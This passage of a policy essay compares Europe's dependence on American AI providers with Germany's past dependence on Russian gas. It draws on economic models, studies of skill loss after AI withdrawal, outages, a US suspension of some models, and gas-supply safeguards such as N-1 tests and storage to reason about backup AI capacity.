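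Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one picks. Researchers tend to test on hard questions, which most models get wrong, so the rates above are a poor guide to everyday work such as drafting letters. But Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found across more than 350 models that errors correlate more strongly as models become more accurate, and when they come from the same provider.

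A cut-off is easier to survive if the replacement model fails on the same questions as the old one, because staff already know where to look for trouble. But such a model is nearly useless for checking the old model's work. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, most of the other models' results correlated at about 0.90, and Claude's and Gemini's at 0.12. By the formula above, a pair at 0.90 is worth 1.05 opinions and a pair at 0.12 is worth 1.8. So a hospital may want a backup that makes similar errors to its main model, and a different model with less correlated errors to check the main model's work.

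### An invented firm loses its main provider

The production function from the gas debate can show how much quick switching limits the damage from losing an AI provider. Suppose a firm gets 80% of its AI from one provider and the rest from rivals, and the main provider suddenly stops. If the firm immediately moves three quarters of the affected work to rivals, it keeps 20% + 60% = 80% of its AI. With AI at 1% of costs (α) and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.05, its output falls by 2.7%, the same as for an economy that loses a fifth of its gas. If it moves nothing, it keeps only 20% of its AI, and its output falls to (0.01 × 0.2^−19)^(−1/19) ≈ 0.255 of its previous level, a drop of about 75%.

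| Share of the affected work that the firm moves, % | AI it keeps, % | Fall in output, % |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 | 92 | 0.2 |
| 75 | 80 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 60 | 24 |
| 25 | 40 | 49 |
| 0 | 20 | 75 |

A firm loses less than 3% of its output if it leaves the last quarter of its work unmoved, but over 20% more if it leaves another quarter unmoved. A firm that has prepared to switch most of its work therefore gets nearly all the benefit, even if a few hard-to-move tasks have to wait.

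These results use values that economists chose for gas, and other values change them a great deal.

| σ | Three quarters moved, α = 1% | Three quarters moved, α = 10% | Nothing moved, α = 1% | Nothing moved, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 5 | 67 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 4 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1 | 11 |

AI's share of a firm's costs, α, matters most when the firm has moved most of its work to AI. Moll and colleagues calculate that, for other inputs, a share of 2% instead of 1% raises the loss from 2.7% to 4.5%. AI's share varies widely between firms. If an employee costs $10,000 a month and the firm has no other expenses besides AI, the median firm in Ramp's data, which spends $16.32 per employee on AI, has an α of about 0.2%. For the heaviest spenders, at $10,200 per employee, α is about 50%, and losing a fifth of their AI would reduce their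 output by 17% at the gas elasticity. A firm's AI bill can also be misleading, because a fall in the price of AI lowers α without making the firm any less dependent.

The elasticity is harder to judge. With any σ below 1, the formula implies that a firm with no AI produces nothing. That is close to the truth for a glass furnace without gas, but clearly false for a law firm that wrote the same contracts by hand in 2022. For most firms today σ is probably above 1, and then losing even four fifths of their AI would reduce their output by only a few per cent, unless AI is already a large part of their costs. But σ can fall. A call centre that has let its staff go cannot take calls without the model, which puts it much closer to the furnace. Substitution gets easier with time after a cut-off, for gas and AI alike, but until then each year of reorganising around AI makes it harder.

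One firm's elasticity of substitution (σ) is also a poor guide to the whole economy's. Moll and colleagues cite Houthakker (1955), who showed that firms which cannot substitute at all may still add up to an economy with an elasticity of 1, because customers take their business elsewhere. If one call centre loses its AI, its clients can switch to another call centre, but not if all the call centres use the same AI provider.

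### People as the fallback

Germans could turn down their heating in 2022 without relearning a skill, but many people who lose an AI service have to go back to doing the work themselves. How much of their own skill they still have depends on how long and in what way they used AI.

Italy provided an early test in spring 2023, when its data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about a month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied software developers during the ban and, according to *Beyond Code* (2025), found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of the Italians' work, although they closed fewer of the bug reports and requests on their lists. Less experienced developers did better. ChatGPT was then only about four months old, so hardly anyone had had time to forget how to work without it.

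Three years later, some heavy users found working without AI much harder. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten people in South Korea, mostly students, to work without AI tools like ChatGPT for four days and keep a diary. They put tasks off, gave some up and accepted lower standards in their writing. Several had misjudged how long ordinary work would take, and a private English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. One student said she would not have joined the study if she had had a programming assignment due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. A few also rediscovered that colleagues gave better help. The researchers picked the ten volunteers for their heavy use, so the study cannot show how common these experiences are.

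Larger experiments have measured the loss of skill itself. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, took it away without warning and set three more problems. In their first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these, and a control group that worked alone throughout solved 74%. Part of this gap was an artefact, because the researchers excluded people who could not solve the easy problems, and weak participants passed this screen with AI help. In a second experiment, the researchers avoided this flaw by testing people beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

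Scores within that average varied with how people had used the assistant. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had scored about the same on the test beforehand, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison does not prove that asking for answers lowered their scores. The sessions lasted around fifteen minutes, and participants' pay did not depend on their results. A nurse who has used a model to rank patients for two years has had far more time to lose that skill, though she also has much stronger reasons to maintain it.

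*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The weaker players may have been the ones who asked, so the more useful finding is that people's results with AI systematically overstated what they could do without it. A manager who uses a team's current results with AI to judge how well it would work without AI will therefore expect too much.

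*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people who had worked on a problem with AI then answered questions about it without help. They did no worse than others, and the less educated did slightly better. But the questions came straight after the work and were about the same problem. The result fits with Liu and colleagues' finding, since remembering what an assistant helped one to work out is easier than solving a new problem alone.

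On present evidence, the number of people a firm keeps matters more than how much each has forgotten. If a call centre cuts its staff from 100 to 40 and a model handles the other 60% of calls, the centre can answer only 40% of its calls when the model stops. That falls to about 37% if the remaining staff have also lost as much skill as the participants in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. A firm that keeps its people but lets their skills decline is therefore much safer than one that keeps a few experts. But most of the savings from AI come from cutting staff.

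### When everyone switches at once

The invented firm could move its work because other providers had spare computing capacity. If a large provider cut off all its customers at once, they would all need that capacity on the same day, so a backup plan that works for one firm could fail when every firm uses it. Suppose the provider handles 40% of all AI work, and its rivals handle the other 60% and have enough spare capacity to do a fifth more. The rivals could take on another 12 percentage points, less than a third of the displaced work. The firm would then keep only 44% of its AI, and at the values used for gas, its output would fall by 44% instead of 2.7%.

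The June 2026 suspension was too limited to test this, but there are signs that spare capacity was small. In May Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, to relax the limits on customers' use of its programming tool, according to Ji, in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. The site added more than 220,000 chips. In July Anthropic was still restricting subscribers' use of Fable 5, and Willison (2026) recalls that it had originally given a shortage of computing power as the reason.

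Gas prices rose as supply tightened, and the users who needed gas least bought less. AI providers ration mainly through usage limits and error messages, so a hospital and an advertising agency might face the same refusal.

Something close to a shared failure happened on the morning of 3 September 2026 (US Pacific time), when OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI all had outages. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it was unusual for all three services to go down at once.

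| Provider | First reported trouble | Resolved | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure problem |
| OpenAI | By 7:45 a.m. | 9:15 a.m. | A routing error, from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. |
| SpaceXAI | By 7:45 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that nobody has confirmed a common cause. The Memphis failure is an obvious candidate for two of the three outages. SpaceXAI apologised to the "compute partners" it affected, and Anthropic rents its Memphis capacity from the same group, though Anthropic has not named the site. OpenAI's failure came more than an hour after Anthropic's. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions a popular online theory that users leaving Claude and Grok overwhelmed ChatGPT.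 OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention a rush, and without data on its traffic the theory remains a guess. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that customers cannot judge the risk of a repeat until providers explain such failures better. A firm that used Claude and kept Grok as its backup would have lost both that morning, although it had done what most advisers recommend.

If a government ordered an AI service cut off, more computing capacity would remain available than after a breakdown. When Gazprom stopped deliveries, the gas stayed in Russia. If Washington suspended every Claude model, the computers that run them would still be in American data centres, and cloud companies could rent them to Anthropic's rivals within days or weeks. Customers can also switch to smaller models, which need less computing power for each answer, much as Germans accepted cooler rooms. Both options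 make AI dependence safer than gas dependence, provided that the computers' owners cooperate.

Data center owners have interests of their own. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) quotes Musk reserving the right to take back the Memphis capacity if Anthropic's AI does things that "harm humanity", and assumes that Musk would decide what counts. Musk's company sells Grok, which competes with Claude. Its position resembles Gazprom's when Gazprom controlled the Rehden gas storage site.

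## Does it matter whether the supplier is an ally or a private company?

Gazprom belonged mostly to the Russian state, which went to war in Europe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to private investors and operate under the law of the United States, which has guaranteed Germany's security since the 1950s. People who reject the comparison between AI and Russian gas usually cite the difference in ownership, the alliance with the United States, or both.

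### How trade becomes power

*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, explains how trade gives one country power over another. Hirschman had fled Nazi Germany, and his main example was how Germany used trade to dominate its smaller neighbours in the 1930s. Imports can strengthen a country directly, for instance by letting it stockpile war materials, which he called the supply effect. His more original idea was the influence effect. If a country can stop a trade that its partner needs more, it can ask for concessions in return for continuing it.

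That influence grows with the partner's gains from the trade, the difficulty and length of adjusting to its loss, and the strength of the domestic groups that live off it. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's imports and exports, while Bulgaria accounted for little more than 1% of Germany's. Ending the trade would have ruined many Bulgarians and barely affected Germany. Hirschman traced this influence to a government's power to interrupt trade. Every sovereign state has that power, whether it owns the exporter or only regulates it.

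Hirschman also measured how concentrated a country's trade is, by squaring each partner's percentage share, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A country with one partner scores 100. German gas imports in 2020 score about 64, if Russia supplied 55% and Norway and the Netherlands split the rest equally. A hospital that divides its AI work equally between Anthropic and OpenAI scores 71 by company and 100 by country. The index ignores how easily a buyer could replace a partner and how likely the partner is to stop the trade. But the hospital's score of 100 by country reflects the fact that a second American provider is no protection against an order from Washington that covers both.

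*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, extended the idea from pairs of countries to networks. Banks, websites and cloud customers gain from joining the network that others already use, so traffic collects at a few hubs, mostly in a few countries. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's owner.

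One example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that banks own and use to send each other payment messages. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, as EU law required. In November 2018 it suspended Iranian banks again after the United States reimposed sanctions, although the EU opposed those sanctions. SWIFT gave way to US pressure even though it was a private body in an allied country whose government wanted the service to continue.

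Russian gas fits Hirschman's account better, because the trade was mainly between one seller and its buyers, and the pipelines gave Moscow little information about the people who burned the gas. AI services fit both theories, because a provider's computers are a hub that receives customers' documents and from which customers can be cut off. But a government that shuts users out can no longer watch them. *Europe's Trump Cards* (Sigl-Glöckner, Inan and colleagues, 2026) lists this loss of intelligence among the reasons why Washington has not used its digital power against Europe as a whole.

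### The gas comparison and its critics

CSIS makes the comparison with gas cautiously. It imagines Washington asking cloud companies to cut off Denmark in a confrontation over Greenland, or using its legal powers to make the Netherlands restrict all exports of chipmaking tools to China. It also cites statements suggesting that cloud services would keep running for at least six months after such an order. That would leave time for diplomacy, but Anthropic's customers had only a few hours in June 2026.

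A Polish essay, Tomasz Markiewka's *At America's mercy. What if Trump ordered us to turn off Gmail?* (Krytyka Polityczna, 2026), makes the argument more bluntly. Markiewka recalls that Poles spent twenty years telling their partners that Russian gas was a matter of security as well as commerce, and he wants Europeans to think about American digital technology in the same way. Poland's record on gas is a reason to take the argument seriously, but being right about Russia does not make Poland right about the United States.

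On 30 June 2026, the day the US government lifted its controls, the German Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warned in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026) that Europe was becoming a digital colony between two AI empires. According to Jurnalul's *Europa riscă să fie deconectată de la inteligența artificială* (2026), he called the restriction on Mythos the first concrete example of an "AI kill switch". French politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left had already reacted similarly.

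Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks they misread the episode. In his reconstruction in *The Anthropic episode*, the administration first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, including Americans, and seems to have been content when that happened. The order singled out foreigners because export control, the only strong legal tool within reach, applies to foreigners.

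He considers the alternatives. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and they exempt informational materials. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders first, which is a much weaker power than recalling a product. No agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug. The government made the same distinction between foreign and domestic use in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption but left Americans free to use it.

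Christakis is persuasive about the order of 12 June. Russia wanted its customers to pay in roubles or weaken their support for Ukraine, while the Commerce Department asked nothing of Europe. But his claim that the measure applied equally to Americans and Europeans holds only for the first two weeks. On 26 June, Washington chose to restore access to Mythos 5 to American organisations first, though security teams in allied countries waited only a few more days.

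The motive for a cut-off affects when it is likely to come and how long it may last, though not the immediate harm to a hospital that loses its software. A supplier that wants concessions will stop deliveries when its customers are weakest, and Gazprom had let its German storage run down before the winter of the invasion. A government worried about a security flaw will act when somebody finds the flaw, which could happen at any time of year. It also has a reason to relent once the provider fixes the flaw, whereas a political dispute can last for years.

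Christakis thinks the dependence can do harm. He thinks the lesson is about procedures, and that Europeans who say they are better off without such models would only weaken their own cyber-defence by rejecting them.

### What private ownership changes

The German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* objects to treating the United States and China as the same kind of risk. American companies can take their government to court, and often do. Microsoft has promised to sue if any government orders it to suspend its European cloud services. A 2017 law requires Chinese companies to support their state's intelligence work, and they have few ways to refuse. The paper also argues that American companies have little reason to go along with extreme measures, such as cutting off cloud access, because they would lose money.

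The legal difference matters most for data. A European ministry that sends documents to a Chinese provider's own service cannot count on the provider to resist a demand for them from the Chinese government. An American provider might resist a demand from its own government, and a judge might side with it. A Chinese open-weight model running on the ministry's own computers sends nothing back to the developer unless someone sets it up to do so.

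Courts are much less useful against a sudden cut-off. Anthropic disagreed with the order of 12 June but obeyed it within hours, and a customer's lawsuit was still undecided when the service returned. Providers may also prefer to avoid a fight. Krytyka Polityczna cites Dutch press reports from early 2026 that, in the case of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Microsoft explicitly suggested to the court what it should do, and that the whole court's email might otherwise have been at risk. If those reports are right, Microsoft could truthfully say that it had not cut off the prosecutor's account.

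Private ownership also means that the officials who cut off supply do not lose the revenue themselves. The Russian state lost much of the income when it stopped the gas, but when the US Commerce Department stopped Fable 5, the loss fell on Anthropic. A company in that position will lobby hard to get its product back, as Anthropic did.

### Would Washington give up the revenue?

Before 2022, the German government trusted that Russia would not give up its gas income. Some Europeans now similarly trust that America will not give up its European customers, and they can point to larger sums than Russia earned from gas. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues estimate that the seven largest American technology companies would earn more than $500 billion a year in Europe if each made 23% of its sales there, as Meta does. But Meta sells advertising to consumers, so its share is an unreliable guide to that of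 a chipmaker such as Nvidia. The estimate also excludes Anthropic and OpenAI.

On this argument, losing the European market would also lower the companies' share prices. Investors value the seven companies at 30 or more times their annual profit because they expect worldwide growth. If the companies lost Europe and that multiple fell to 22, the long-run median for large American companies, they would lose about 30% of their market value. Roughly a quarter of contributions to 401(k) accounts, the main American workplace pensions, goes into these companies, so savings invested in that proportion would shrink by about 7.5%. Because these savers vote, their losses would matter to American politicians.

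Russia's example suggests that the prospect of losing revenue is a weak restraint on its own. Its gas exports earned between 3% and 4% of GDP in 2021, but it stopped most of its pipeline deliveries to Europe the next year. Even $500 billion is under 2% of the American economy. Gazprom had nowhere else to send the gas from its western pipelines, whereas an AI provider that loses its European customers can sell the same computing capacity to Americans the next day. Capacity has been scarce enough for Anthropic to ration its subscribers' usage, so a frontier provider may depend less on European customers than Gazprom did on German ones.

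American politics probably protects Europe better than American companies' interest in revenue does. *Will American Power in Europe Run Out?* (Besch and Varma, 2026) describes the crisis of January 2026, when President Trump pressed his claim to Greenland. The EU threatened to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that lets it retaliate against economic pressure. Markets fell, few Americans supported the president's plan, and he backed down at Davos. President Putin faced no comparable pressure at home in 2022. Besch and Varma concede that the threat worked partly because the plan was unpopular, and that a demand with real support among Americans would be a harder test.

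The June suspension was a different kind of test because the officials behind it thought they were closing a security hole. A threat of retaliation can deter a government that wants something from Europe, but it has little effect on officials with that motive. European leverage played no visible part in ending the suspension, which officials lifted once Anthropic had a new filter and had promised closer cooperation.

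European imports of American liquefied gas have quadrupled since 2021, and the United States now supplies 58% of Europe's liquefied gas, according to Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues. Europe thus replaced a good part of its Russian gas with fuel from the country that already supplied its cloud computing, its AI models and much of its defence. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues expect the coming glut of liquefied gas to favour buyers, which would reduce American leverage over the gas supply. Until then, a serious quarrel with Washington could affect all of these supplies at once, and a ministry that plans only for the loss of its AI service has not planned for this harder case.

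### Machines, turbines and uranium

Europe's best-known counter-threat is to withhold the machines made by ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the equipment needed for the most advanced chips. The argument is that if the US government cut off Europe's AI, Europe could cut off the machines behind American AI. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues, who are otherwise optimistic about European leverage, think this threat is weak. ASML buys from more than 5,000 suppliers, and its light sources come from Cymer, its American subsidiary. Parts cross the Atlantic several times before a machine is finished, so the US government could stop production too.

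A recent warning came in October 2025, when the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Beijing restricted exports within days, and Honda expected to lose production of 110,000 cars.

Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues prefer products whose supply chains stay in Europe. European companies provide about 80% of America's imports of enriched uranium. Germany closed its own reactors but still has a stake in this trade through Urenco, a Dutch, British and German company. Siemens Energy leads the market for the medium-sized gas turbines that data centres use to generate their own power. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues estimate that withholding these turbines could cost American cloud companies up to €50 billion in delays, while Siemens Energy would lose at most €7 billion in revenue.

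These levers work slowly. Reactors take new fuel every 18 to 24 months and have stockpiles, and withholding turbines would delay only data centres that are not yet built. A provider can cut off an AI service the same day. Germany's mutual dependence with Russia had the same weakness, because Russia had reserves and could go without gas sales for longer than Germany could go without heating. The levers could still deter planned coercion if Washington believed that Europe would use them.

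Creating that belief would take some effort. To use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the Commission must propose doing so and win the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. During the Greenland crisis, President Macron called for using it, but Chancellor Merz did not. German exporters have more to lose from a trade war than French ones, much as German industry had more to lose from a gas embargo.

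### What Berlin says and what it does

Merz has nevertheless become increasingly frank about dependence on America. In September 2025, he said that Germany depended far too much on American software, according to *Germany's Merz says Europe still far too dependent on software from US* (Arab News, 2025). The following February, he told the Munich Security Conference that great powers fear their own dependencies and exploit those of others, and that technologies and supply chains are becoming instruments of power (Merz, 2026, *Unsere Freiheit behaupten wir mit unseren Nachbarn*). The speech could serve as a summary of Hirschman. At the Frankfurt stock exchange, he said that Europe's need for technological independence "also applies to the United States of America", according to Energy Daily.

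Eleven days after the June suspension, Chancellor Friedrich Merz spoke to German industrialists and mentioned neither the suspension nor Russian gas. He admitted that two years earlier he would have used the term "technological sovereignty" only with great reluctance, if at all (Merz, 2026, *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Tag der Industrie*). He named reducing technological dependence as a joint aim with France and promised to at least quadruple Germany's computing capacity for AI and other heavy calculation by 2030. *Minister fürchtet wachsende Abhängigkeit von außereuropäischer KI* (2026) reports that his digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, warned in September of growing dependence on American AI.

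Critics say that the government is doing the opposite. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (2026), by the campaigner Markus Beckedahl, says the government believes that nothing can happen to Germany once American companies have built enough data centres there. He cites the welcome Nvidia and Amazon received at an investment summit, and plans for the intelligence services to use Google's cloud software. Beckedahl opposes the government's approach, and ministers would no doubt describe their thinking differently.

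If he is roughly right, Berlin has returned to the reasoning behind the asset swaps with Gazprom. Germany could in principle seize a data centre, and the chips would be useful, but the swaps did not stop Russia from ending gas deliveries.

A related proposal is that Europe should tie its factories and industrial data closely to the American AI laboratories and gain influence by becoming useful to them. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, by the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), calls this plan a recipe for further capture. Her opponents could answer that Europe has few frontier models of its own to use instead. On Hirschman's reasoning, the plan would help only if the laboratories came to need European data more than European factories needed the models. But factories usually find it harder to change their processes than laboratories do to find another source of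 data.

### How Washington ranked its allies

The United States has tried to define which countries count as allies for AI. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Germany, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. All other countries faced a limit on most purchases.

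Ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland, a NATO ally that hosts American troops, was in the middle tier with Portugal, Austria, Greece and the Baltic states. The standard limit for a middle-tier country was about 50,000 advanced chips over three years, less than a quarter of the number in SpaceX's Memphis data centre. Governments could double the limit by signing an agreement with Washington, and approved companies could build more. The European Commission protested that the rule divided the EU's single market.

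The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The status of these countries under American policy therefore changed twice in four months through no action of their own.

Under the tier rule, allies at least knew how they would be treated. The letter of June 2026 put a user in Berlin in the same position as one in Beijing. Christakis quotes a former US official who called it "absurd" that American policy allowed exports of advanced chips to China while stopping Canadians in the United States from using a leading model. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, links the brief shut-off to Europe's desire for AI sovereignty and thinks Washington has the means to reduce it.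 Clear rules for allies would be one way to do so, though the fate of the tier rule suggests they might not last.

### Satellite navigation

Europe has faced an ally's monopoly before. The US military runs GPS, the satellite system that phones, ships and aircraft use to find their position. Until May 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, which could put positions off by up to about 100 metres, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the signal in a region. The European Commission proposed its own civilian system, Galileo, in 1999.

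In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers that the planned signals of Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, could interfere with military GPS. President Chirac of France warned that without Galileo Europeans would become vassals of the United States. EU transport ministers approved the project in March 2002. In 2004 the EU and the United States agreed to make their civilian signals compatible and to keep Galileo's other signals away from the American military band, so that American forces could jam those signals without losing their own. The allies settled the dispute by negotiation, which neither Germany nor Poland managed with Gazprom.

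Galileo began its first services in December 2016, seventeen years after it was proposed and eight years late. Private investors had dropped out in 2007, leaving taxpayers to pay. The Americans never cut Europe off from GPS in that time, but having a second system has still been useful. Most phones now use both, and when a fault took Galileo down for about a week in July 2019, its users carried on with GPS and hardly noticed.

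The EU has also shut out an ally. When Britain left the EU, it lost its role in developing Galileo's encrypted service for governments and armed forces, although it had helped pay for the system and remained in NATO. Britain looked into building its own satellites but gave up in 2020.

Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, shows that Europe can replace an ally's monopoly without breaking the alliance. It took seventeen years, from 1999 to 2016, which was tolerable because a position on a map doesn't go out of date. A European AI model that took even three years to match today's best American model would be several generations behind when it arrived.

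## Which safeguards against a gas cut-off work for AI?

The EU adopted its first rules to protect against a gas cut-off in 2010, after disputes between Russia and Ukraine, and replaced them in 2017 with a regulation prompted by Russia's seizure of Crimea. Some of these rules helped when Russia stopped deliveries in 2022. Others were better suited to a broken pipeline than to a hostile supplier. A hospital that copied those for its AI would be better protected against an outage than against a provider that deliberately cut it off.

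### The N-1 test

Engineers often require a system of N parts to keep working after it loses the largest one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1938* (2017) applies this rule to gas. Each member state adds up the gas that could enter its network in one day from import pipelines (EP), its own wells (P), storage sites (S) and liquefied-gas terminals (LNG). It subtracts the capacity of the largest single piece of infrastructure (I) and divides the rest by peak demand (D), meaning demand on a day so cold that it comes once in 20 years:

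N−1 = (EP + P + S + LNG − I) / D × 100

The result must reach at least 100%. With pipelines from several directions and the largest storage sites in the EU, Germany passed comfortably. An EU stress test after the Crimea crisis also found the country well prepared, according to the economics ministry's report *Versorgungssicherheit bei Erdgas* (BMWi, 2017). The ministry warned in the same report that a very long stop of all Russian deliveries would eventually force Germany to restrict gas use.

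Both findings could be true, as in a hypothetical country that needs 5 TWh of gas on its coldest day. Its pipelines can bring in 5.5 TWh, its wells can produce 0.2 TWh, and its storage sites can supply 4 TWh when full.

| What the country loses | Gas still available, TWh a day | Result, % |
|---|---|---|
| Its largest pipeline (1.5 TWh) | 8.2 | 164 |
| Every pipeline that one seller fills (3.5 TWh) | 6.2 | 124 |
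| The same pipelines, with storage so low that it delivers only 1 TWh | 3.2 | 64 |

Only the first row is the official test. Its formula covers pipes and terminals, whoever owns the gas inside them, for a single day, whereas Russia withheld gas for months and had left its German storage almost empty beforehand. A country's result can even improve as it becomes more dependent on one seller. If the same seller built another 1.5 TWh pipeline, the official result would rise from 164% to 194%, so by this measure Nord Stream 2 would have made Germany safer.

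The regulation also requires countries to keep households supplied for 30 days in an average winter after losing the largest piece of infrastructure. The European Court of Auditors, in *Security of the supply of gas in the EU* (2024), describes the condition as losing the largest supplier, which would have been a much harder requirement for Germany. The auditors add that even the countries that considered a total Russian cut-off in their 2018 risk assessments thought it highly improbable.

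Germany's record of reliable gas supply reassured its officials. Volk, an official of the Federal Network Agency, wrote in *Gas-Versorgungssicherheit in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2018) that the average German gas customer lost supply for about two minutes a year. He thought that liquefied gas landed in neighbouring countries could smoothly replace pipeline gas. The two-minute figure counted interruptions from burst pipes and similar faults. An AI provider's uptime figures have the same limitation, because a service that has been available 99.9% of the time can still become unavailable for 18 days on a government's order.

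### An N-1 test for AI

A hospital group could run the test on its own AI use if it counts sellers and governments, as well as equipment, as possible points of failure. Suppose its software sends 1,000 requests an hour at its busiest. The main American provider will handle up to 1,200, and a second American provider is contracted to handle up to 600. An open-weight model on the group's own computers can handle 250, and staff can handle 100 by hand.

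| What the group loses | Requests it can still handle per hour | Share of peak demand, % |
|---|---|---|
| The main provider | 950 | 95 |
| Both American providers | 350 | 35 |

The group narrowly fails the ordinary test and badly fails the one that matters after a US government order. It does not need to buy three times as much computing power, because it can put urgent work first, as the EU does in a gas shortage by protecting households and essential social services before industry. If 300 of the 1,000 requests concern urgent patients, the 350 requests the group can still process cover 117% of them, and the letters to family doctors can wait a week or go back to the typists.

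For the result to be meaningful, the group should count the second provider's capacity only if the contract reserves it, because thousands of other customers may want the same computers at the same time. It should also count a model only for tasks it has tested that model on.

### Storage, and what a stored model needs

Germany had no minimum for gas storage until April 2022, when parliament ordered owners to fill their sites to 90% by 1 November each year. Germany has since relaxed the targets. FNB Gas' *Bericht zur Versorgungssicherheit* (2026), by the long-distance network operators, describes how the relaxed targets worked in the winter of 2025–26. The sites were 75.1% full on 1 November, just above the legally required average of about 72%. On 8 January they supplied 54% of the gas entering the network, while Germany's new liquefied-gas terminals could have supplied at most 8.5%. By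 February the national average still met the target, but several sites in the south and north-east had fallen well below their own targets.

Traders normally fill storage in summer because they can sell the gas for more in winter. In early 2026, gas for the next winter was at times cheaper than summer gas, especially after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February. By 6 May traders had booked only 74% of the storage space for the next winter. The network operators therefore propose a reserve of 24 TWh, about four days of peak winter demand, that nobody may sell in normal times, and a duty on suppliers to hold another 63 TWh on 1 February. Full storage makes their network easier to run, so they have an interest in it, but the reversed prices support their argument that the market alone will not provide it.

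The AI counterpart to stored gas is a stored model and the chips to run it. The model does not run out, and storing it costs little. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, fits on a disk that costs a few hundred euros at most. The chips cost far more. Woodward and Rogoyski report that its developer, Moonshot AI, recommends running it on at least 64 chips, although 14 would be enough to hold it in memory. They put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, 64 chips would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million before electricity and staff. Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. It should fit on a single server with eight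 large chips.

A hospital can reserve backup AI capacity without owning it. Germany's gas market operator pays companies to stand ready to deliver gas if the network runs short, whether or not it calls on them. FNB Gas lists payments of about €51 million for regular cover in the first three months of 2026. In February, with storage already low, the operator paid another €59 million for extra cover in the south and north-east for two half-months. The late cover cost more for a shorter time, and a customer who tries to reserve AI chips on the day of a cut-off should expect the same.

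The reserve chips can also be used when there is no emergency. Some German factories pay less for gas under contracts that let the network operator cut them off in a cold spell, as happened in February 2012. A health ministry could likewise use its reserve chips for work that can stop at any moment, such as sorting old archives, and give hospitals the use of those chips when a provider fails.

### How good is the fallback?

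Which safeguards work depends much more on the task than on the model. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes the most useful trial for public administration. Since January 2025, Portugal's government website has had a chatbot, run by a large technology company, that answers questions about more than 2,300 public services. The researchers built a competing chatbot on their own computers at the University of Lisbon. It used Gervásio 70B, an open-weight model adapted to Portuguese, and looked up the relevant government web pages before answering.

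Both systems answered 146 plain questions, then the same questions in a more rambling form, as a citizen might type them. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 5 by how closely it matched the correct one. On the plain questions, the local system scored 4.14 and the commercial one 4.02. On the rambling questions, the local system scored 3.97 and the commercial one 4.01. The local system's narrow lead on the plain questions depended on the web pages. Without them, the same model scored 3.53.

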